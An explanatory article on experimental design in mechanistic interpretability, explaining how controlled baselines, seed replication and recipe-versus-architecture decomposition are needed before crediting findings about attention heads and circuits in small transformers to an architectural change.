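# Controlled Baselines for Crediting Interpretability Findings to Architecture in Small Transformers

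## What it means to credit a finding to an architecture

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, usually of text, and it underlies almost all current language models. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how such a network computes its output by examining its internal parts. Some researchers change the transformer's design, most often its attention mechanism, then train a small model with the changed design and study its internals. If the internals are easy to read, crediting the change requires a comparison with a second model that has ordinary attention and has gone through the same training and measurement. If the second model is just as easy to read, the change does not explain why the first one is.

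### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe everything that follows as a series of additions to these vectors. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out normalisation, one layer does this:

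h′ = h + Attn(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream that enters the layer, Attn is the attention layer and MLP is the feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that position and at each earlier one, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result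 to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head takes information from, and the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues emphasize that one can study the two separately.

The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It projects the position's vector into a larger space, applies a simple non-linear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back. Researchers call the coordinates in the larger space neurons.

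The architecture is the model's fixed structure, which consists of its layers, attention rule and connections. The recipe is everything else that goes into training, including the data and their order, the tokenizer, the objective, the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, and the number of training tokens. Standard attention means softmax attention in which every head has its own query, key and value projections. Many widely used models depart from it. Llama 3, for instance, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. The baseline is the standard-attention model that researchers train and measure for comparison with a modified one.

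### What counts as a finding, and why the models are small

An interpretability finding is a statement about what some part of a trained model does. The simplest kind assigns a readable role to an attention head. In small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mostly to the previous token, and others they named induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Potter" and later "Mrs" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes into the position of "Potter" the information that "Mrs" came just before. In the second layer, the key at "Potter" carries that information and matches the query at the later "Mrs", so the induction head attends to "Potter" and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. To test this account, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random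 tokens repeated three times, where the usual statistics of which word follows which don't help, and the heads still behaved as described.

The two heads form a circuit, a subset of a model's components that suffices to produce one behaviour. Other findings concern features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in a model's activations, often a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences it. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many readable features from a one-layer transformer. To compare models, researchers must turn such findings into numbers, such as the count of heads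 with a readable role, the size of the smallest circuit that does a task, or the share of neurons that a person can explain.

Much of this work uses models with a few million parameters, the learned numbers in the matrices. One reason is that small models are easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest transformers they could, with two layers or fewer, hoping that the patterns they found would recur in larger ones. Some familiar structures appear even in very small models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies induction heads in a model with 14 million parameters. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found an attention sink in another model of that size, where heads place much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is.

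The other reason is cost. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters on a laptop processor. They argue that a model readers can retrain in minutes is more useful for such questions than a large one they must take on trust. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, puts the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model once on a trillion tokens at roughly $100,000, and so varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs. At that price, testing two architectures under two recipes with three repetitions each would take twelve runs and cost $1.2 million. Small models make the repetition affordable, but their results may not carry over to other sizes.

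### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher trains one transformer with a new attention rule and finds some property P in it, say twelve heads with readable roles. The write-up might then assert any of the following:

1. This model has P.
2. Models of this architecture tend to have P.
3. The architecture causes P.

Inspecting the model is enough for the claim about that one model, provided the inspection suits what P asserts. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence about model internals using computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observed correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Decoding a concept from a layer with a classifier shows a correlation, while disabling a head and seeing the output change shows the effect of an intervention.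 In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the reported evidence supports. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute it to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results. Still, moving from a weaker claim to a stronger one is evidently common even before a finding is credited to an architecture.

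A claim about what an architecture tends to produce needs several training runs with different seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. Rizwan and colleagues measured sink mass, the average share of attention that lands on the first token, in three softmax models that were identical except for the seed. The values were 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. Someone who had trained only one of these models could have correctly reported a strong or weak sink in that model, depending on the seed, but couldn't have told what softmax models generally do.

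The causal claim also needs a comparison. Suppose ten seeds of the new architecture each yield about twelve readable heads. Standard attention, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, might have yielded twelve too. Induction heads, for example, are quite readable, but they form in ordinary two-layer models, so finding them in a modified model is no evidence in favour of the modification. They do, however, support a causal claim about depth. Elhage and colleagues report that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. The mechanism explains this difference between architectures, because the second head works on information that an earlier head must have written.

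Disabling the new component in the trained model is not a substitute for a baseline. Such an ablation shows only that this model, having trained with the component, now relies on it. If the component had been absent from the start, the other weights would have developed differently and might have produced P by another route. Testing a claim about architecture therefore requires changing the architecture before training begins. The same reasoning applies when the factor of interest is part of the training. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) compares four language models that apply the same layers repeatedly, one of which was trained with a randomly varying number of repetitions. It calls the comparison observational because that model also differed from the rest in size, tokenizer, data and recipe. It proposes training one architecture twice on identical data and varying only the repetition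 schedule.

### The effect and its decomposition

Write M(a, r, n, s) for the measured property of a model with architecture a, recipe r, size n and seed s, and write M(a, r, n), without the s, for its mean over seeds. The effect of architecture a₁ over architecture a₀, at recipe r and size n, is then

E(r, n) = M(a₁, r, n) − M(a₀, r, n).

The recipe and the size are the same in both terms. A comparison that sets a new model with its own recipe against an older baseline measures something else, namely M(a₁, r₁) − M(a₀, r₀), where the size is constant and drops out of the notation. Subtracting and adding M(a₀, r₁), the old architecture under the new recipe, gives

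M(a₁, r₁) − M(a₀, r₀) = [M(a₁, r₁) − M(a₀, r₁)] + [M(a₀, r₁) − M(a₀, r₀)].

The first bracket is the architecture term, E at recipe r₁. The second is the recipe term, the effect of the new recipe on the old architecture. The recipe is a confound here, a factor that differs between the compared models along with the architecture and could itself cause the difference. If the models also differ in size, the same method gives a third term for size. The identity always holds, but calculating the two terms requires training the model missing from the original comparison, the old architecture with the new recipe.

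Suppose a new model has 12 readable heads and a published baseline has 5. When the researcher retrains the baseline with the new model's training recipe, it has 10. Of the 7-head gap, 5 heads therefore come from the recipe and 2 from the architecture. A paper that compared only the new model with the published baseline would have credited all 7 to the architecture.

Recipe terms are probably not negligible in real studies. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation in batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size, and that the frequency and reliability of repeated word pairs in the data strongly affect whether they form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changing the training data of a 14-million-parameter model made its induction heads stronger or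 weaker without changing their role. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed models of about a billion parameters through training and found that some strong induction heads later fade. In OLMoE, the scores of the two most selective heads fell from 165 and 156 times the reference level when the circuit formed to 3 and 1 times that level by the end of training. A count of readable heads may therefore differ between two models merely because one trained for longer.

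The data of Rizwan and colleagues allow the decomposition with real numbers. Their task was to retrieve a value planted in a sequence of filler tokens. Softmax models that trained only on the final answer had a sink mass of 0.049. When the objective also included predicting the next token at every position, the figure was 0.316. A gated variant, in which a learned factor can scale down what each head outputs, reached 0.261 under that fuller objective. Imagine now that someone had compared the gated model with the softmax model that trained on the answer alone. The gap is 0.261 − 0.049 = 0.212, and the gate appears to make the sink five times larger. The decomposition gives

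0.212 = (0.261 − 0.316) + (0.316 − 0.049) = −0.055 + 0.267.

The recipe accounts for more than the whole gap, and the architecture term has the opposite sign. The architecture term is also uncertain, because the softmax model alone ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across seeds, and Rizwan and colleagues call the gate comparison inconclusive. They nevertheless state in their abstract that the training objective produces the sink, "not the architecture". The experiment supports the claim about the training objective for one softmax architecture. But a large recipe term does not imply that the architecture term is zero, and their estimate of the architecture term is too noisy to show whether it is.

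Removing one confound may leave others in place. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a speed comparison between two language models that at first ran on different versions of the serving software. That comparison showed that the two complete systems behaved differently, but nothing about the effect of architecture. A second run used the same software for both models, but they still differed in training, scale and tokenizer as well as architecture.

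### When the effect depends on recipe and size

The decomposition above compares the architectures under the new recipe. One could as well compare them under the old one:

M(a₁, r₁) − M(a₀, r₀) = [M(a₁, r₀) − M(a₀, r₀)] + [M(a₁, r₁) − M(a₁, r₀)].

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) takes this route. A language model proposed new architectures together with their training recipes. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers retrained the architectures with the fixed recipe of a competing method, einspace. The architectures still beat einspace on four of six tasks.

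The two routes can give different answers. In the invented example, suppose the new architecture has 9 readable heads when trained with the old recipe. Switching to the new architecture then adds 9 − 5 = 4 readable heads under the old recipe, but 12 − 10 = 2 under the new one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size is the difference between the two architecture terms, here 2 − 4 = −2. When there is an interaction, no single number describes the effect of the architecture.

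In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fill all four cells. They trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, with and without a gate on the output of attention, at each of two learning rates. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. Perplexity is not an interpretability measure, but the same arithmetic applies.

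| | Learning rate 0.004 | Learning rate 0.008 | Recipe term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 7.421 | 9.195 | +1.774 |
| With gate | 7.288 | 7.325 | +0.037 |
| Architecture term | −0.133 | −1.870 | |

The gated model at the higher rate beats the ungated one at the lower rate by 0.096. One route splits this into −1.870 + 1.774 and the other into −0.133 + 0.037. Both are exact, and the architecture terms differ by a factor of fourteen. The reason is that the ungated model had trouble converging at the higher rate. When Qiu and colleagues added extra normalisation to it, its perplexity came down to 7.407, which leaves the gate an advantage of only 0.082. So the figure of −1.870 mostly reflects how badly the plain model tolerates a high learning rate. That is a real property of the architecture, though a reader who wants to know how much a gate helps a well-trained model should take the smaller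 number. (The table has one value per cell, with no spread across seeds.)

A controlled comparison therefore establishes its result only for the conditions under which it was run. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of reference models for comparing datasets, states that the difference between two of its runs is the effect of swapping the dataset under one shared protocol, and that another tokenizer, architecture or optimiser could change the ranking. Similarly, in a comparison of architectures, another dataset, tokenizer or optimiser could change the result.

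The effect of an architectural change can also depend on model size. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the activation function in the feed-forward layers, added a normalisation step after it, and kept all other settings the same as in the baselines. Raters who did not know which model a neuron came from judged whether they could explain it. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the explainable share rose from about 35% in the baselines to about 60%, but at 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%. The raters saw 60 neurons per model, so each of these differences has a standard error of about nine points from sampling alone. The gain at 64 layers may be zero, and the evidence that it is smaller than at other sizes is suggestive at best. The researchers have also since become pessimistic about the measure, which considers only a neuron's strongest activations.

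The contrast is sharper for the gate. It cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in the large models of Qiu and colleagues, but only from 31.6% to 26.1% in the million-parameter models of Rizwan and colleagues, a drop well within the noise. Rizwan and colleagues point to the gates' average opening, which was 0.686 in their models and 0.116 in the large one. After 1,500 training steps, the small models had not learned to close their gates. The two studies differ in both model size and length of training, so we can't tell which is responsible.

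Sometimes two architectural changes interact. Allen-Zhu compared two designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory, one of which also has a rule for correcting the memory's contents. The design with the rule did better at every size from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. When both designs were given a light component that mixes each token's vector with those of the previous three tokens, their average scores on 13 benchmarks were within 0.3 points of each other. The correcting rule may have served mainly to mix neighbouring tokens, and without testing the extra component, researchers would have credited the rule with more than that.

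Interactions are harder to estimate than simple effects, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and includes the noise from all four cells. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment on whether removing some position-related terms from attention changed the benefit of one way of presenting the data over another. The first estimate of the interaction was −0.69. The researchers then found that the two architectures had started from different weights despite sharing a seed. The program drew its random numbers in a different order for each, so 53 of the 140 tensors (blocks of weights) that the models had in common began with different values. After the researchers copied the shared weights from one model to the other, the estimate was +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The simple effect remained, as the reduced architecture still performed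 worse overall.

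## Why comparing released models does not isolate attention

Researchers often compare architectures using models that other teams have released, because downloading a model costs much less than training one. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compares two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia has standard attention, while Qwen2.5 has grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head (one key projection and one value projection). Venkatesh finds that circuits occupy far fewer heads in Qwen2.5 and attributes the difference to the grouping.

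If a layer has h query heads and n key-value heads, each key-value head serves r = h/n query heads. Counting from zero, query head i uses key-value head ⌊i/r⌋. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so r = 6. Query heads 0 to 5 share one set of keys and values, and heads 6 to 11 share the other. Each query head still has its own queries, and so its own attention pattern, and it has its own part of the output matrix. Grouping is meant to save memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and grouping makes that store r times smaller.

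### The three tasks and their results

In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". Performance is measured as the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. In the induction task, the model completes a pair of random tokens that occurred earlier in the sequence. The factual task uses 493 facts with one-token answers. For each task, Venkatesh ranks the heads, disables them in order, and counts how many must be disabled to remove 80% of the performance.

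| Model | Layers | Query / key-value heads per layer | Indirect object | Induction | Shared facts | Model's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 / 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 / 16 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 / 32 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 / 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 / 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
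| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 / 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are the closest pair in size. Their respective counts are 2 and 1 for indirect objects, 22 and 6 for induction, and 50 and 1 for shared facts.

A gap of one head on indirect objects means little. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in seed. For each run, they looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from a prompt with a different answer, make the model give that other answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five. Their test measures which heads are sufficient, while Venkatesh's measures which are necessary, so the counts are not interchangeable, but the seed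 alone can change such a count by more than one.

The number of heads found to matter for induction depends heavily on the measure. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, disabled three heads in Pythia 1B and removed 94% of its induction accuracy, whereas Venkatesh needed 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B. Xu measured how often the right token ranked first, which was only 4% of the time before the ablation, while Venkatesh measured the loss. Other evidence supports Venkatesh's higher count. In the ten Pythia-160M runs, He and colleagues found no set of fewer than twelve heads that carried induction. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), disabling the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit, depending on the model.

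Venkatesh's table also shows that Pythia-160M's loss on the induction task is 7.7 higher than random guessing would give, and Venkatesh concludes that the model has no measurable induction circuit. This looks like a problem with the test rather than a missing circuit, because Xu removed nearly all of the model's induction by disabling two heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also lists three induction heads in the model, including one of the two Xu disabled.

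That leaves factual recall, where the gap is by far the largest. Here "shared" means known to all the models of one family. The Pythia models share 84 facts and the Qwen2.5 models share 230, so the two families answered different questions. The prompts differed as well, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen2.5 answered questions. How much the choice of facts matters is plain from Pythia-6.9B, whose count is 93 on the shared facts and 4 on its own. The Qwen2.5 count of 1 does not change between the sets, and Venkatesh takes this as a sign that grouped circuits are more stable. But the shared facts make up 70% to 86% of each Qwen2.5 model's own set, compared with 24% for Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap is 92%, the count does not change either. (The entry for Qwen2.5-0.5B is doubtful, because the text says that its factual recall takes eight ablations to break.)

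### What differs besides the grouping

"Architecture, Not Scale" states in its introduction that the study isolates the attention mechanism. In the limitations section, however, Venkatesh correctly concedes that "we cannot fully separate architecture from training", which contradicts the title. The model families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe, so isolating the effect of attention would take matched models trained with and without grouping.

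The Pythia and Qwen2.5 models closest in size also differ in depth and head count, with 24 layers of 16 heads in Pythia and 28 layers of 12 in Qwen2.5. Pythia computes the attention and feed-forward layers in parallel from the same input, while Qwen2.5 computes attention first and adds its output to the feed-forward layer's input. So even if architecture alone explained a difference in findings, several architectural features could be responsible.

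Testing three sizes per family does not separate the effect of attention from that of the recipe. Every Pythia model combines standard attention with the Pythia recipe, and every Qwen2.5 model combines grouped attention with the Qwen2.5 recipe. Each comparison is therefore M(a₁, r₁) − M(a₀, r₀), in which both attention and recipe change. Separating them would require a Pythia model with grouped attention or a Qwen2.5 model without it, and neither exists, so the six models provide only two observations about attention.

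Released families are better suited to questions about size and training time, because the recipe stays nearly constant within a family. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used Pythia to follow circuits across model sizes and 154 checkpoints per model. Comparisons between families are harder to control. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B differ not only in training corpus but also in training tokens (300 billion versus 3,048 billion) and heads per layer (8 versus 16), so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the corpus, contrary to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*

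Venkatesh nevertheless considers grouping the simplest explanation, and the proposed mechanism is plausible. The query heads in a group share one value head, so they can pass on only what it extracts from each token. Training might therefore concentrate the information for a task in a few value heads, where standard attention would let it spread over many. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes grouped models as easier to analyse because they have fewer keys and values. Another grouped model, Qwen3-1.7B, also shows evidence of concentration. In *HydraHead* (2026), disabling about 1% of the model's 448 heads destroyed its ability to retrieve a planted fact, while disabling random heads did much less damage. That experiment had no standard-attention counterpart, so it cannot show that grouping is the cause.

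Venkatesh's further reason is that disabling one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it. This is also true of a model with random weights, so it describes the size of the intervention, not what the model has learned.

### What one ablation removes

Disabling one head in Pythia-1.4B removes one sixteenth of a layer's attention, while disabling one key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B removes six query heads, or half of a layer's attention. If each counts as one ablation, the grouped-query model will look more concentrated even when it isn't.

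To see how much the unit of ablation can matter, suppose both models are as diffuse as possible, so that every head contributes equally to a task and the damage is additive. Pythia-1.4B has 24 × 16 = 384 heads, so reaching 80% damage takes 308 ablations. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 × 2 = 56 key-value heads, so it takes 45. The unit of ablation alone produces a ratio of almost 7, which is larger than the observed ratios for indirect objects (2) and induction (3.7) but far smaller than the ratio for shared facts (50).

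In Venkatesh's indirect-object result, a "head" in the Qwen2.5 models is most likely a key-value head together with all the query heads that share it. The table refers only to heads, but an appendix lists the five most important ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B as heads 6 to 10 of layer 0. Only query heads have numbers that high, and all five belong to the same group. The top five in the other two Qwen2.5 models are also neighbours within one group. The appendix explains that ablating one key-value head ablates a whole row of query heads, so each score probably came from disabling the shared values. If so, the single "head" in the result is six query heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the others. By that count, Pythia-1.4B has the smaller circuit, with two.

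The induction and factual tables do not specify the unit of ablation. If the ablations worked the same way for induction, the six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B disabled between 6 query heads (if all six were in one group) and 36, compared with 22 in Pythia. The caption of a separate table on layer 0 says that the experiment disabled every attention head in the layer, but the text attributes the same figures, such as a 97.2% loss of factual accuracy in the 1.5B model, to a single key-value head. Both can be right only if the layer's other key-value head contributes nothing.

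Researchers who intervene on grouped attention for other purposes take the sharing into account. *QK-Wanda* (2026), a method for deleting weights, scores a key weight by its effect on all the query heads in the group, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that changing the shared values affects the whole group at once. Query heads can also be disabled individually. Xu does this by setting one head's output to zero just before the output matrix, which works the same way in both kinds of attention. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores the query heads of a group separately because their output weights differ. Conversely, one could disable Pythia's heads six at a time.

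Some circuits in Qwen2.5 are small when measured in individual query heads. He et al. tested instruction-tuned versions on recalling the capitals of countries, swapping head outputs at the last token. Producing the answer required three heads in the 0.5B model, two in the 1.5B and three in the 3B. They did not run this task on Pythia, so it is unknown whether standard attention would have needed more heads.

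### Whether damage at layer 0 shows a circuit

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive ablation for both indirect objects and facts is at layer 0, the first layer. In the 1.5B model, it is the same head, number 6, for both tasks. The tasks have little in common, and every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so the ablation may have damaged the model in general instead of removing a circuit for either task.

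In Venkatesh's controls, disabling a random head in a middle layer did not hurt performance on indirect objects, and disabling attention at other layers did not hurt factual recall in the 1.5B model. These controls show that disabling just any head does not produce the result, but they don't address what is special about the first layer (layer 0). That would require a control within layer 0 and a measurement of how well the damaged model still predicts ordinary text.

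Xu did both in a model with 51 million parameters that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Disabling four particular heads in layer 0 cut retrieval accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15 but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Disabling four other heads in the same layer left retrieval accuracy at 0.85. These results are good evidence of a circuit. Disabling all 16 heads in the layer cut retrieval accuracy to a similar 0.13, but raised the ordinary loss to 3.96. Disabling the whole layer and measuring only retrieval therefore could not have distinguished the circuit from general damage. Layer 0 seems to be fragile in other models too. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), removing it cut retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less in all three models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which uses less compute.

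Ablation can also make a component look specific to a task when it contributes the same thing on every prompt. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, shows this by comparing ablation with patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. Let α be the amount a component contributes on a given prompt, and β the effect of each unit of that contribution on the answer's score. Patching from prompt A into prompt B changes the score by β(α_A − α_B), while ablation changes it by −βα_B. If a component contributes 10 on every prompt, patching it has no effect and ablating it lowers the score by 10β. A head in layer 0 that prepares every text in the same way would behave like this. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) replaces a head's output with its average rather than with zero to preserve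 any constant contribution.

The layer-0 explanation does not cover indirect objects in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the decisive heads are in the last layer. However, the one ablation there still removes seven query heads, so the problem with the ablation unit remains.

### A closer match between released models

Some released models have more in common. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, which has no attention and instead updates a fixed-size memory at each token. Both models use the same tokenizer, were trained on the Pile, and have residual streams of the same width. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, but each Mamba layer performs the functions of both attention and a feed-forward layer.

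Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of Pythia and Mamba. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. The best correlations averaged 0.74. Matching Pythia against another Pythia trained with a different seed gave 0.76, and matching two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81, which is about as high as the method can go. Of the 0.07 gap between this ceiling and the Mamba result, a new training run accounts for 0.05 and the change to Mamba for the other 0.02. A comparison with RWKV, another model without attention, gave similar results with slightly lower correlations.

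The reference points make this study more informative than the comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5, which has no estimate of how much two Pythia runs would differ. Still, the 0.02 gap can't be attributed to architecture alone. Wang and colleagues treat differences in initialisation and training as part of the architectural change, and they had only one other Pythia seed to compare with. The search also favoured Mamba, which had twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate features, about 590,000 against 295,000. A larger pool makes a good match by chance more likely, so the real gap may be somewhat wider.

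Models with similar features can also use different mechanisms. Both models do induction by storing each token with the one before it, but Mamba writes this information into its memory one position later than a transformer would, a difference the feature correlations don't show.

Later work on these families has the same limitation. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) compared attention sinks in Pythia with their counterparts in Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2. In Mamba-2, 27% to 35% of heads responded to exactly two classes of token, compared with 2% to 12% in Pythia. The study suggests that a projection shared by Mamba-2's heads plays a part, but acknowledges that it did not isolate head dimension, memory size or training data. Its threshold for classifying a head also means something different in each architecture.

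### The experiment that would settle the claim

To test whether grouping concentrates circuits, one would train the same model with different numbers of key-value heads, keeping the data, tokenizer, depth and number of query heads fixed and tuning the learning rate for each version. This is feasible at the sizes in question. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with many combinations of query and key-value heads, but measured only their loss. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation model of about a billion parameters, trained with 14, 7, 2 or 1 key-value groups for its 14 heads. The final losses were all 3.27 or 3.28, so it should be possible to compare the circuits of such models without a large difference in ability confounding the comparison.

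Each version would need several seeds because the ten Pythia runs varied so much, and the ablations should disable single query heads in every version. If Venkatesh is right, the number of heads needed for 80% damage should fall as the number of key-value heads goes from 14 to 1. If it falls only when the researchers disable whole groups, the concentration comes from the unit of ablation.

It takes less compute to start from one trained model with standard attention, merge the key and value heads within each group, and train the merged model further to recover its performance. The unconverted model must then get the same additional training. Comparisons with pruned models need this control too. Conversion studies do not necessarily include it, because they aim to produce a good converted model. In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024), the original model was trained on 55.8 million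 tokens, the version with eight groups on 111.6 million, and the version with four groups on 223.2 million. A difference in circuits between those models could come from the longer training.

Conversion is also a narrower test than training from scratch. A converted model begins with circuits that formed under standard attention, and brief further training may leave them largely in place. If its circuits became more concentrated than those of the unconverted copy, that would be good evidence that grouping has an effect, but finding no such increase would not rule out an effect in a model trained with grouping from the start.

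## Choosing and sizing the comparison models

Released models rarely share a training recipe, but a researcher who trains the comparison models can use the same one for all of them. The researcher still has to decide which models to train. A modified transformer usually differs from a standard one in several ways, often including size, so one baseline isn't enough to answer every question about it.

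### Which baseline answers which question

A standard-attention model with the same depth, width and number of heads shows whether the architectural changes together affect interpretability. If this baseline is just as easy to interpret, there is little reason to train more comparison models. If it is harder to interpret, at least one of the changes is responsible, but this comparison doesn't show which.

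Identifying which architectural change is responsible for a finding requires intermediate variants, which have some of the changes but not all. With two changes, there are two such variants, and training both also shows whether the changes interact. Many researchers instead train a single sequence of models, each of which adds one change to the previous model. This requires training fewer models, but it can't show whether the changes interact.

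Changes to an architecture tend to add or remove parameters, and extra capacity might affect results wherever it is added. A size-matched baseline tests for this. In the 15-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues, the gate on the attention output added 201 million parameters and lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. They also enlarged the ungated model in three ways, with more key-value heads, more query heads, or more blocks in the feed-forward layers. These changes added between 50 and 400 million parameters, and the best lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Extra capacity of these kinds therefore explains at most about 0.07 of the gate's 0.27 reduction in perplexity. In their 1.7-billion-parameter models, Qiu and colleagues instead matched sizes by narrowing the feed-forward layers of the gated version.

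The paper does not report first-token attention for the enlarged baselines, so the interpretability finding lacks a size-matched comparison. However, another variant, which gates each head with a single number, adds only 1.6 million parameters (about 0.01% of the model) and still cuts first-token attention from 46.7% to 7.3%. The added capacity is not a plausible explanation for that drop.

When a size-matched baseline is too expensive, one can estimate what it would have achieved. *M3Former* (2026) describes a component that mixes information across layers and adds about 1.4% to a 100-million-parameter transformer. The researchers fitted a curve to the loss of ordinary transformers of several sizes,

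L(N) = E + A(N/N₀)^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ is 100 million and E, A and α are fitted constants. The curve predicts that making the ordinary model 1.44% larger would lower its loss by 0.0043. The new component lowered it by 0.0850. The estimate covers only a larger transformer of the usual shape, and the same parameters in some other form might have done better. For an interpretability score, the researcher would first have to measure how the score changes with size in standard models, which few have done.

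### Equal parameters, tokens or compute

Two models of different design can seldom be matched in every respect. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of models that apply the same layers several times, lists what each kind of match tests. The table below adapts that list to small models and adds matching on loss.

| Held equal | Question | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Which design uses a given number of weights better? | Compute per token, width, depth |
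| Training tokens | How do the designs differ after the same data? | Compute, size |
| Training compute | Which design does better for a given training cost? | Number of tokens, size |
| Loss | Which design is easier to read at a given predictive ability? | Whatever the researcher adjusted to equalise the loss |

The choice of what to match can change the result considerably. The survey gives the example of an ordinary transformer with 315 million parameters and a looped model with 167 million. After both trained on 20 billion tokens, the looped model's loss was 0.008 lower. But it needed less compute per token, so with the same compute as the ordinary transformer it could train on 27 billion tokens, and its loss was then 0.031 lower. Both results are valid, the first for equal training tokens and the second for equal compute.

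Matching training time can reverse the ranking. *T^2MLR* (2026) adds a recurrent connection to the middle layers, which makes training take 2.24 times as long. When the ordinary transformer was trained for that long, its average score on a set of language tasks rose from 42.8 to 45.3, and it overtook the new model. Matching the number of optimiser steps isn't enough, because steps can differ in length. The *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reached the baseline's quality in 1.93 times fewer steps but only 1.64 times faster, because each step took longer.

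For a claim about internals, it is usually better to train the models on the same number of tokens than with the same compute. Extra tokens give circuits more time to form or fade, which reintroduces a difference in training recipe. Equal compute matters more to someone deciding which model to build.

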